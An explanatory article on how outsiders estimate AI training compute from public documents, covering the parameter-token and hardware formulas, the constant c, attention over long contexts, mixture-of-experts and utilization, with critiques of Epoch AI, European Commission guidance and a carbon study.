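# How reliable are estimates of AI training compute made from public documents?

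## Training compute and the two formulas used to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication in the format computers use for numbers with a fractional part. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks and forecasts AI development, estimated that the largest training run known in September 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about seventy million times as much as the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, which took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the calculation in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*.

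FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second measures the speed that chip makers quote. The two are easy to confuse because their abbreviations look almost the same. Many chips do a multiplication and an addition in a single instruction. Epoch AI counts this as two operations because chip datasheets usually do, and researchers who count it as one get totals half as large. The total also depends on whether one counts only the main training run or also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

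### Why outsiders estimate it

Forecasters want to know a model's training compute because models trained with more compute generally perform better. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) describes compute as a key driver of AI progress and the basis of many predictions about future capabilities. Researchers also want the figure to help them judge whether a new model beats an old one because its developer found a better method or just used more compute.

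Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that no other metric is currently better for identifying the models that deserve scrutiny. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study of the same main title for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gave practical reasons for using training compute. A developer can estimate it before the run starts and knows it before release. Outside parties such as cloud companies can check it without seeing trade secrets. Because compute costs money, a threshold mainly affects the developers with the most resources. They also conceded that the link between compute and capability has weakened,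 since developers now get large gains from techniques applied after the main training run.

Few developers publish how much compute they use for training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found that training compute was among the topics they were least open about. Some companies disclose less than they used to. For example, AI21 Labs gave a figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the 2024 edition of the index but none for 2025.

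Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. It adds that outsiders can estimate training compute independently, but the formulas require these withheld figures, so estimators have to find substitutes from press reports, benchmark scores or similar models. Stanford HAI says its own comparison of American and Chinese models "cannot be fully substantiated" for recent years because developers of the American models have not reported their compute.

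### The parameter-token formula

One way to estimate training compute is to count the operations that the model itself requires. A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model, and training consists of finding good values for them. A token is the unit in which a language model handles text, usually a word or a piece of a word. During training the computer makes a forward pass, in which the model turns the input into a prediction, and then a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to make the prediction better. Each token costs a roughly fixed number of operations per parameter, so the total is a simple product:

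**Training compute ≈ c × parameters × training tokens**

The constant c is usually 6, made up of about two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

Training a hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would require an estimated 6 × (10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Both inputs, training tokens and parameters, are easy to misread. The number of training tokens counts every token processed, including repeats, so it can be much larger than the dataset. In the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of a language model whose developer had only 61 billion tokens of text but trained on them 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens. An estimate that used the documented dataset size instead would be 164 times too low. Mixture-of-experts models send each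 token through only part of the network, so the right parameter count for them is the number of active parameters, those used to process one token. This can be far below the total that the developer advertises.

### The hardware formula

The other way is to ask how much work the machines could have done. Developers train large models on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), often thousands at once. Each type of chip has a peak speed, the most operations per second that it can do in theory, which the manufacturer prints in a datasheet. For Nvidia's H100 it is close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Real runs fall well short of the peak, because chips wait for data to arrive from memory and from other chips. Utilization is the share of the peak that goes into the operations the model requires,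 typically 30–50% in large runs according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database. This gives:

**Training compute = number of chips × time × peak FLOP per second × utilization**

Suppose the developer of the invented model used 500 chips for seven days, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a utilization of 40%. Seven days are 604,800 seconds, so the total is 500 × 604,800 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. This matches the earlier answer because the numbers were chosen that way. With real models, an estimator seldom has all the inputs for both calculations, and often has to assume some of them even for one.

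The usual place to look is the model card, a short document that a developer publishes with a model to describe it and how it was made. In another of the European Commission's examples, the developer of an image generator reported on its model card 200,000 GPU-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran) on Nvidia A100 chips. The Commission put the peak speed at 300 trillion FLOP per second and assumed a utilization of 50%, which gives about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A utilization of 30% would have given 6.5 × 10²², and a reader cannot tell from the model card which estimate is closer. For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

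### Factors, percentages and logarithmic scales

Both formulas multiply their inputs together, so errors in the inputs multiply too. If the parameter count used is 1.5 times the true value and the token count is twice the true value, the estimate is three times the true value. If the token count is instead half the true value, the errors partly offset each other and the estimate is 25% too low.

Researchers therefore state the error as a factor. "Within a factor of 3" means that the true value lies between one third of the estimate and three times the estimate. For the invented model, that range is 4 × 10²² to 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The confidence labels in Epoch AI's database also state error as a factor, from 3 to about 30.

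The same reasoning applies to charts. If Grok 4 were at the top of a linear axis 20 centimetres tall, the invented model would be a twentieth of a millimetre above the bottom, and nearly every other model in history would also be near the bottom. On a logarithmic axis, each equal step multiplies the value by the same amount. Stanford HAI plots training compute since 2003 on an axis from 10⁹ to 10²⁷ FLOP, where each gridline is a thousand times the one below. A factor-of-3 error bar has the same length anywhere on such a chart and extends equally far up and down. It also looks short, so a reader can easily forget that its upper end represents nine times as much compute as its lower end.

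Relative error, the kind people usually give as a percentage, is the difference between the estimate and the true value, divided by the true value. For small errors it says nearly the same thing as a factor. For large ones it is lopsided, as a few estimates of a model with a true training compute of 10²⁴ FLOP make plain:

| Estimate (FLOP) | Factor error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10²³ | 10, too low | −90% |
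| 5 × 10²³ | 2, too low | −50% |
| 9 × 10²³ | 1.1, too low | −10% |
| 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1, too high | +10% |
| 2 × 10²⁴ | 2, too high | +100% |
| 1 × 10²⁵ | 10, too high | +900% |

Relative error can't go below −100% for an underestimate, but it has no upper limit for an overestimate. Averaging relative errors therefore makes a method that underestimates compute look more accurate than one that overestimates it by the same factor.

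The size of a percentage error also depends on whether it is measured against the estimate or the true value. The European Commission lets AI providers use any method to estimate training compute, so long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% "of the reported estimate". A provider that reports 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore have used anywhere from 0.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which means its report could be up to 43% above the true value or 23% below it. This is still a far tighter standard than a factor of 3, and it is meant for companies that can read their own logs.

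### Two public datasets

Researchers have applied these methods to thousands of models. The best-known collection is Epoch AI's database, which in July 2026 held more than 3,500 models from 1950 onwards (some sources still give an older count of 3,200). Epoch AI began the database for its report "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" and has added to it since. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) gives the database's purpose as research into trends in the history and future of AI.

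To serve that purpose, Epoch AI's staff look for models that set a record on a recognised benchmark, received over 1,000 citations, had more than a million monthly users or were historically important. They also label "frontier" models, which were in the top ten by training compute when they came out, and "large-scale" models, which used more than 10²³ FLOP. When a developer has published a model's training compute, Epoch AI enters that figure; otherwise it estimates one if it can. The database includes closed models such as GPT-4, sometimes on thin evidence. It does not include every model, as Stanford HAI warns its readers, and some entries have no compute figure.

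*Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, May 2026) aimed to estimate the total carbon dioxide emissions from training open models. It used data from Hugging Face, the main website where developers post models for others to download, which has more than two million repositories. The study kept those with over 5,000 downloads and removed duplicates, which left 5,227 models. It estimated that training these models emitted about 60,000 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, give or take 24,000.

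Training compute enters that total because few developers report emissions. After removing implausible entries, Wang and colleagues had usable emissions disclosures for 292 of the 5,227 models, under 6%. For many of the rest, they first estimated compute, using the parameter-token formula with c = 6 for language models and other formulas for image models. They divided the FLOP by the chips' speed to get the training time, then multiplied by the chips' power draw and adjusted for cooling and interruptions to get the electricity used. They multiplied that by the carbon intensity of the local grid to get emissions. For models with even less documentation, they estimated emissions from the parameter count or from the average of comparable models.

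When emissions are calculated from compute, an error in the FLOP figure causes a proportional error in the carbon figure. If c is 10% too low, every emissions figure calculated with it is also 10% too low. The more the total relies on disclosed emissions or energy use, the less such an error affects it.

Different errors matter to the two projects. Someone who looks up one model in Epoch AI's database, perhaps to check it against a legal threshold, cares about the error in that estimate. Wang and colleagues could tolerate large errors for individual models as long as the error in the total was acceptable. A forecaster who uses the database to measure how fast training compute is rising cares about the error in the growth rate. One of these errors can be small while another is large. If one badly chosen constant makes every estimate in a dataset 20% too low, the total is also 20% too low,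 but the growth rate is correct because the ratio between years doesn't change. If estimators keep assuming 30% utilization while developers raise theirs from 30% to 50% over several years, every estimate stays within a factor of 2 of the truth, but growth looks slower than it was.

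## The constant in the parameter-token formula

Estimators look up each model's parameter and training token counts, but they seldom look up the constant c, which nearly everyone sets to 6. Wang and colleagues give 5 to 8 as the typical range. Using 5 would lower an estimate by 17%, and using 8 would raise it by 33%. Whether c can be that far from 6 depends on the model's design and the length of its training texts.

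### Where the 6 comes from

A language model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and multiplies that vector by a series of large parameter tables. The computer multiplies each parameter by one number from the vector and adds the result to a running sum, so the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token.

The model is a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. For each layer, the backward pass calculates how the parameters should change and how the prediction error would change if the layer's input changed. The second result is used in the calculations for the preceding layer. Epoch AI's guide to estimating compute explains that each of the two calculations takes about as many operations as the layer's forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes about four operations per parameter, which added to the forward pass's two makes six.

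The constant of 6 ignores two small effects. The first layer has no layer before it, so it skips the second job, but in a model with 126 layers that changes the total by less than 0.3%. The training program also uses some operations to adjust each parameter, but only once per batch of data, and Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a batch size of 16 million tokens for its largest model. The adjustments would matter with very small batches, which developers of large language models don't use. For such batches, Epoch AI puts the backward pass at three times the forward pass, which gives a constant of 8.

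The derivation also assumes that the model uses each parameter once per token. Many image models apply the same parameters at every position in a picture, so Epoch AI counts connections instead of parameters for those models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) brought the rule into wide use for language models, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still calls it the standard approximation.

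### Attention over long inputs

Some of the arithmetic involves no parameters. In attention, the model relates each token to the tokens before it by multiplying their vectors together. Longer texts have more earlier tokens to include, so the amount of arithmetic per token grows with length.

Kaplan and colleagues' formula for the forward pass includes the operations attention performs on earlier tokens. It uses the model's width d (how many numbers are in each token's vector), its number of layers L, and its context length n (how many tokens it reads at once). For each earlier token, a layer uses about 2d operations to measure how relevant that token is and another 2d to add in its contribution. A token has n/2 others before it on average, so attention takes 4d × n/2 = 2nd operations per layer. For a model with N parameters, the forward pass therefore takes 2N + 2Lnd operations per token.

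In the standard design, each layer has about 12d² parameters: 4d² in the tables that prepare and combine the vectors for attention, and 8d² in the rest of the layer. So N ≈ 12Ld², and the extra share due to attention is

**2Lnd ÷ 2N ≈ n ÷ 12d**

or the context length divided by twelve times the width. The backward pass triples both parts of the cost and leaves the share unchanged. The constant is then

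**c ≈ 6 × (1 + n ÷ 12d) = 6 + n ÷ 2d**

| Width | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 32,768 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 7.0 | 10 | 22 | 70 |
| 4,096 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 10 | 22 |
| 8,192 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 14 |
| 16,384 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 10 |

The last three widths are those of the Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. A model's parameter count grows roughly with the square of its width or faster, so an unadjusted constant of 6 is more accurate for large models than for small ones.

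Researchers disagree by a factor of two about the attention term. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) notes that two well-known papers put it at double Kaplan's figure, and suggests that they probably counted pairs of tokens that need no calculation. In most language models, a token can attend only to earlier tokens, which rules out half of all possible pairs. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds the same doubling in a 2021 formula by Narayanan and colleagues. Erben and colleagues suggest using that formula for training on very long texts, where the doubling matters most.

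The larger figure is correct for a model that reads text in both directions, as many text classifiers do. With a width of 1,024 and inputs of 512 tokens, attention adds about 8%, so c is 6.5.

### A check on Llama 3.1 405B

Erben and colleagues tested the plain formula on Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and their more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. They report that Meta trained the model mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of training on texts of 131,000 tokens.

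The attention correction accounts for the gap. At a width of 16,384:

- Contexts of 8,192 tokens add 8,192 ÷ (12 × 16,384), or 4.2%.
- Contexts of 131,072 tokens add 131,072 ÷ (12 × 16,384), or 67%.
- The weighted average is 0.95 × 4.2% + 0.05 × 67%, or 7.3%.

Raising 3.8 × 10²⁵ by 7.3% gives 4.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within half a percent of the detailed figure and corresponds to an effective constant of 6.4. Nearly half of the correction comes from the 5% of training on very long texts. Erben and colleagues evidently did not count the unneeded pairs of tokens, because that would have made the correction 14.6% and the total about 4.35 × 10²⁵.

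The rule of thumb still works here, although Llama's layers differ from the design that Kaplan and colleagues had in mind. By the dimensions Meta published, each layer has 11.9d² parameters, which happens to be very close to 12d². The actual compute may also be a little lower than either calculation, because Meta packed several documents into one sequence and blocked attention between them. If the training software skipped the blocked pairs of tokens, it did less computation.

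### Narrower models and longer texts

Since c = 6 + n ÷ (2d), the constant reaches 8 when the context is four times the width. Llama 3.1 405B would need a context of 65,536 tokens throughout training to reach that value. A model with a width of 4,096 would need 16,384 tokens, and one with a width of 2,048 would need only 8,192, a common context length in training.

One model illustrates how close to 8 the constant can come in a real training run. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes a code-writing model with 32 billion parameters, 64 layers and a width of 6,144. Its compute formula uses the same attention term as that of Kaplan and colleagues. The team trained the model on 8 trillion tokens at a context length of 8,192, then on 5 trillion more at lengths of up to 131,072.

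The constant c was about 6.6 in the first stage. In the second, it would have been nearly 16 for full-length texts if every layer had attended to the whole text. The team limited attention in three of every four layers to the previous 8,192 tokens, which reduced c to a little over 9. The average over both stages is about 7.6, so an estimate made with c = 6 is 21% too low.

That is an upper limit, because only about 30% of the documents in the second stage were longer than 65,000 tokens and this team also blocked attention between documents. An outsider would need the distribution of document lengths to make a better estimate, and developers seldom publish it. A model's advertised context length is a poor substitute because it is the longest text the model accepts, which can be many times the typical length in training.

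### The European Commission's test for a "large" model

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommends c = 6 for some "dense large" language models. A dense model uses every parameter on every token. Footnote 13 defines a large model as one whose parameter count is "significantly larger than one twelfth" of the number of tokens in its context, which the Commission says makes the compute used for attention negligible.

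Kaplan and colleagues, whom the Commission cites for the formula, tested whether c = 6 is a good approximation by comparing one twelfth of the context length with the model's width. The Commission appears to have used the parameter count instead of the width, which makes the test far easier to pass because widths are in the thousands and parameter counts in the billions. The smallest model to which the Commission applies the formula has 600 million parameters and would fail only with a context of about 7 billion tokens. In practice every language model passes, including those for which c = 6 is badly wrong. A model with a width of 1,024 and a context of 8,192 tokens, for example, needs a constant of about 10.

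Even the original condition is loose if read literally. When the width is one twelfth of the context, attention takes as much compute as everything else together, and c is 12. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore attention because their contexts were 1,024 tokens and most of their models were far wider than one twelfth of that.

The 30% error that the Commission allows gives a better test. If a provider reports an estimate made with c = 6, the error from leaving out attention stays within that margin as long as the context is less than 3.6 times the model's width. The limit is about 59,000 tokens for a width of 16,384, but only 7,400 for a width of 2,048. This assumes that the estimate has no other errors.

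The mistake could affect how the Commission classifies a model. One of its examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP, and a constant of 8 would raise the estimate to about that threshold.

### Which parameters to count

The choice of parameter count can matter as much as the choice of constant. A language model has an embedding table, with one vector for each entry in its vocabulary, and first looks up the vector for each token. A lookup takes no arithmetic, so these parameters add nothing to the compute. An output table of the same size turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. The model multiplies by this whole table, which takes the usual six operations per parameter. Some models use a single table for both purposes, and then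 it counts once.

Kaplan and colleagues left both tables out. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* measured the effect on a series of small models. Leaving out the output table lowered the count by 93% for a model with 5 million parameters and by 8% for one with 900 million. Attention added 10% to 21% across the same series, at a context of 2,048 tokens. For the smallest model, the n ÷ 12d rule predicts that attention adds 178%, but it actually adds 11%, because nearly all of that model's parameters are in the output table and few are in the layers that use attention.

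Two estimators can use the same formula, with the same constant of 6, but count parameters differently. Pearce and Song point out in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) that Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings from the parameter count, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them in the 2022 Chinchilla study.

The difference is slight for large models. Input embeddings for Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 entries take up 2.1 billion parameters in the 405-billion-parameter model, about 0.5% of the total. In the 8-billion-parameter model they take up 0.5 billion, or 6.5%, which lowers c from 6 to 5.6. Attention at 8,192 tokens then adds about 0.8, bringing c to 6.4, the same as for the 405-billion-parameter model. The table above implies that attention adds 1.0, but the smaller model has more parameters for its width than the standard design.

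### Encoder-decoder models

Some models, especially those for translation and summarising, have two halves: an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output. Each token passes through only about half of the parameters, so the constant should be about 3.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used a constant of 3 for Google's T5 models in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. They left out attention, which they estimated is typically under 10% of the total compute. For the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, they got 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) also uses 3.

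Wang and colleagues use a constant of 7. They attribute this to differences between model designs in the balance between attention and other operations, but those differences cannot make up for T5 using only half of its parameters for each token. To raise the constant from 3 to 7, attention would have to use more compute than the rest of the model combined. For the largest T5, a constant of 7 gives 7.7 × 10²² FLOP, 2.3 times Brown and colleagues' figure.

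Epoch AI's worked example for the original Transformer, also an encoder-decoder, seems to give yet another constant. The model has 213 million parameters and trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens. Epoch AI estimates 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which implies a constant of 4.4. Part of the difference comes from what counts as a token. Epoch AI counts each token as passing through both the encoder and the decoder, which is right if each one stands for a pair of tokens, one in the original sentence and one in the translation.

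The example also mistakenly takes the input to each attention layer to be 64 numbers wide, although the model's vectors have 1,024. With the full width, Epoch AI's method gives about 9.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a third more. The constant is then 5.9 for each pair of tokens, or 2.9 for each token, in line with Brown and colleagues' 3. The error is well within the factor of 3 that Epoch AI allows for its most certain entries, but it shows that a detailed count can be less accurate than the simple formula it is supposed to improve on.

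### Frozen parameters and reinforcement learning

Developers often adapt an existing model by freezing its parameters and training a small number of new ones. LoRA, a popular method of this kind, adds small trainable tables alongside the frozen parameters. Each frozen parameter still requires two operations per token in the forward pass. It usually requires two more in the backward pass, which must go through the frozen parameters to reach trainable ones in earlier layers. The backward pass skips only the calculation of how the frozen parameters themselves should change. Erben and colleagues therefore count four operations for each frozen parameter. If all the trainable parameters come after the frozen ones, the backward pass never reaches the frozen part and the count is two.

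Wang and colleagues multiply the number of frozen parameters by 0.2 to 0.5 before applying their constant, c. With c = 6, that gives 1.2 to 3 operations per frozen parameter per token. The low end is impossible because the forward pass alone takes two operations, and the high end is below the four that LoRA normally needs. The correct factor is therefore between one third and two thirds.

Suppose a developer trains 20 million new parameters in a model with 8 billion frozen ones, on 100 million tokens. At four operations per token for each frozen parameter and six for each new one, the total is 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Wang and colleagues' factor gives between 1.0 and 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Putting only the trainable parameters into the formula would give 1.2 × 10¹⁶, about 270 times too low. Even the correct figure is tiny compared with the compute used to train the original model.

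In reinforcement learning the constant is higher than 6. The model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the model then trains on its own text. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses 8 for each generated token, or 10 if a fixed copy of the model also processes the text as a reference. If generating the answers counts as training, an estimator who adds these tokens to the other training tokens and multiplies by 6 will undercount this stage by 25% to 40%.

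### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks, called "experts", and a small routing table that picks a few of them for each token. The constant stays at 6, but it applies only to the active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) = 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 31 times too high and above the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

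Wang and colleagues also use active parameters, but multiply by 1.5 for "routing and system-level overheads", which in effect raises c to 9. The measurements they cite in support are about time. In one study, sending data between chips took 34% of each training step. In another, by Meta, chips ran at 115 trillion operations per second on a mixture-of-experts model and 160 trillion on a dense one, a ratio of 1.39. Waiting for data adds time but no arithmetic. Routing does add some arithmetic, but the routing table has only one column per expert and is tiny compared with the experts.

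A correction of this kind has some justification in a carbon estimate, because slower training keeps chips switched on for longer and waiting chips still draw power. But it belongs in the step that converts FLOP to hours. Wang and colleagues already include a factor there for communication and other delays, so they risk counting part of the same loss twice. Their paper estimates 30 tonnes of CO₂ for OLMoE, a small mixture-of-experts model, against a disclosed 18, which is consistent with double counting. If their figure includes the correction, removing it would leave 20. One model isn't enough to confirm the problem, but anyone who reuses their FLOP figures for another purpose should divide out the correction.

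Erben and colleagues confuse energy use with the number of operations in the opposite direction. They note that an operation in BitNet, a design that stores each parameter in about one bit, uses about 38 times less energy than one in the usual 16-bit format. They divide 6 by 38 and suggest a constant of 0.16. But using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations, and the European Commission tells providers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision.

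### Is 6 "conservative"?

Wang and colleagues call 6 a "conservative baseline" within their range of 5 to 8. They present their emissions total as a lower bound, so they presumably mean that using 6 is unlikely to overstate emissions. This is mostly true for dense models that process text in one direction. Attention can only raise the constant, which was 6.4 for two Llama models and at most 7.6 for CWM in the examples above. A value near 5 requires short texts and a model with about a sixth of its parameters in input embeddings, a share found only in small models with large vocabularies.

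The top of the range is harder to justify because contexts would have to average four times the model's width. Repeating the forward pass to save memory would also bring the total to 8 operations per parameter, but the European Commission lets providers exclude that repeated work. For a large dense model trained mostly on texts of a few thousand tokens, 6 to 7 is a realistic range, and 6.4 would be a better single guess than 6.

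The constant of 7 for encoder-decoder models and the effective constant of 9 for mixture-of-experts models both make estimates too high, by more than the usual 6 makes other estimates too low. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues widen the range to between 5 and 12. A constant of 12 would double the usual estimate. It requires an average context length of twelve times the model's width, or about 49,000 tokens for a model as wide as the smaller Llama 3. Their sensitivity test varies the whole FLOP figure by 30% in each direction, which is equivalent to varying the constant between 4.2 and 7.8. That covers nearly all of the range in their main text but less than half of the range in the appendix.

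## Chips, hours and utilization

The hardware formula doesn't use parameter or token counts, so it is useful when a developer keeps those secret. Developers sometimes publish how many chips they used and for how many hours, but outsiders usually have to guess the utilization.

Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, a model that OpenAI released in 2020 to generate pictures pixel by pixel. OpenAI wrote that training the largest version took "roughly 2500 V100-days" (the V100 is an Nvidia chip). It did not give the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers because a large company had trained the model, and in that format the V100 has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second. With an assumed utilization of 30%, the calculation is:

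- 2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds = 2.16 × 10⁸ chip-seconds
- 2.16 × 10⁸ × (125 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²² FLOP at full speed
- 2.7 × 10²² × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Erben and colleagues put the usual utilization for language models at 20–60%. At 20%, ImageGPT's training compute would be 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, and at 60% it would be 1.6 × 10²². If ImageGPT's utilization was in that range, Epoch AI's estimate is between half and 1.5 times the true value.

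### Number of chips

A data centre can be designed to hold far more chips than the developer uses to train a given model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes a network designed to connect up to 16,384 chips, but the company installed only a little over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". An estimate based on the design's maximum would be eight times too high.

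A correct count of installed chips can exceed the number used for training. The AI company Reflection trained its Beam model on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips, which come in racks of 72. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026), the run used 64 chips in each rack and left the other eight as spares or for less urgent work. The 96 racks therefore held 6,912 chips, 12.5% more than the run used.

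For closed models, the size of the developer's cluster may be the only figure that the press reports. Erben and colleagues cite reports of about 25,000 A100 chips for GPT-4, and of 100,000 H100s at xAI's Memphis site in July 2024. They expect developers to use as much of a cluster as possible for training, but acknowledge that a run may not use all of it.

The number of chips can also change during a run. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model whose long-context stage took about 20 hours on "up to" 512 A100 chips. Multiplying these figures gives 10,240 chip-hours, about five times the roughly 2,000 the paper reports. The team presumably used all 512 chips for only a small part of that time.

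### Hours

When a developer publishes total chip-hours, readers do not need to know how many chips ran at each moment to estimate training compute. Some developers report server-hours instead, and a server usually holds four or eight chips. A reader who mistakes server-hours for chip-hours will usually get an estimate four or eight times too low.

The estimate also depends on which hours the developer included. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) gives 2.664 million H800-hours for pre-training (the main training run), 119,000 for extending the context length and 5,000 for later training. Using the total of 2.788 million to estimate pre-training alone would overstate the compute by less than 5%. The pre-training figure exactly equals the report's 14.8 trillion training tokens multiplied by its 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, so DeepSeek probably calculated the hours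 from the training speed instead of adding them up from logs. If so, the figure leaves out any time lost to failures.

Reflection's figure for Beam includes time lost to other work and interruptions. Pre-training lasted 21.9 days, of which the cluster spent 1.7 on other work. The run was also interrupted 103 times. Training typically resumed within ten minutes, but took another half an hour or more to return to near full speed. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into training steps that contributed to the final model.

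Ignoring these losses would make an estimate much too high. At a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP per second each, 6,144 chips could do 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 21.9 days. Reflection reports a utilization of 21% when training was running smoothly, which would give 5.5 × 10²⁴. That is 64% higher than the 3.3 × 10²⁴ given by the parameter-token formula for Beam's 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion training tokens. Reflection also reports an average utilization of 18%, which includes the slow periods after restarts. Using that figure and counting only 77% of the time gives 3.6 × 10²⁴, which is 8% above the parameter-token estimate.

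Erben and colleagues consider the effect of failures minimal, citing an estimate that failures every three hours reduced utilization by only about 1% when Meta trained Llama 3. Beam's training was interrupted less often, about once every five hours, but Reflection lost roughly an hour of normal training each time. An outsider therefore needs to know how quickly a run recovered from failures as well as how often it failed.

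Chip-hours have an advantage over token counts because they normally include repeated work. For example, the developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, ran one training stage of the 32-billion-parameter version twice, with the data in a different order, and averaged the resulting parameters (*Olmo 3*, 2025). An estimator who counted that stage's tokens only once would miss half of the stage's compute.

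### Peak speed

Chips calculate faster with numbers that have fewer bits. Erben and colleagues note that 8-bit formats typically double the speed of 16-bit ones. The estimator therefore needs to know which format the developer used, but many papers omit it. Epoch AI's 2022 guide suggests assuming 32-bit for models trained before 2019 and 16-bit for later large models from companies. Epoch AI now uses a language model to classify number formats in its database, and found a 4% error rate when it tested this method on 192 models.

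The number format used to train MedBERT, a small medical model, is hard to guess. Its developers trained it for a week on a single V100 but did not report the format or whether they used the chip's tensor cores, which are special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. Epoch AI says the missing details could change the compute estimate by a factor of 4. At 30% utilization, a week of training comes to 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP using the chip's full peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second, or 5.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP using a quarter of that peak.

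An estimator who can't tell which is right could choose 1.1 × 10¹⁹, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and be within a factor of 2 of both. But the utilization is also a guess, and varying it from 20% to 60% widens the range to between 3.8 × 10¹⁸ and 4.5 × 10¹⁹, a factor of 12. Epoch AI uses MedBERT to illustrate its "Likely" label, which allows a factor-of-10 error in either direction.

The same uncertainty affects ImageGPT. If OpenAI had trained it without tensor cores, the chips' peak speed would have been a quarter of what Epoch AI assumed. That would reduce Epoch AI's estimate to 2.0 × 10²¹ FLOP, well below the figure for 20% utilization.

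Nvidia's datasheets also list "sparse" speeds, which ordinary training cannot reach. They apply when half of the parameters in each small group are zero, so the chip can skip those multiplications. According to Epoch AI's guide, they are relevant only for running finished models. The normal, or "dense", speed is half as high. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives dense 16-bit peaks of 312 trillion FLOP per second for the A100 and 989 trillion for the H100. The H100's sparse 16-bit speed is about 1,979 trillion, which is also its dense 8-bit speed, so readers can't tell from the number alone which one a source means.

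For the newer GB200, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) starts from Nvidia's sparse figure for a rack of 72 chips. Dividing it by 72 and then by two gives a dense 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP per second per chip. Reflection used 2,250 trillion for the closely related chips that trained Beam. Confusing the two chips would cause an error of 11%, but forgetting to halve the sparse figure would double the estimate.

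### Model and hardware FLOP utilization

Utilization in the hardware formula means model FLOP utilization (MFU). *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that developers calculate it by multiplying the tokens processed per second during training by the operations the model requires per token, then dividing by the peak speed of the chips.

A hardware estimate is not an independent check on a parameter-token estimate if its utilization figure was calculated with the parameter-token formula's constant. Reflection, for example, calculated its published utilization by assuming six operations per active parameter for each token, which is the constant in that formula. Any error in the constant carries over to the utilization and to hardware estimates that use it.

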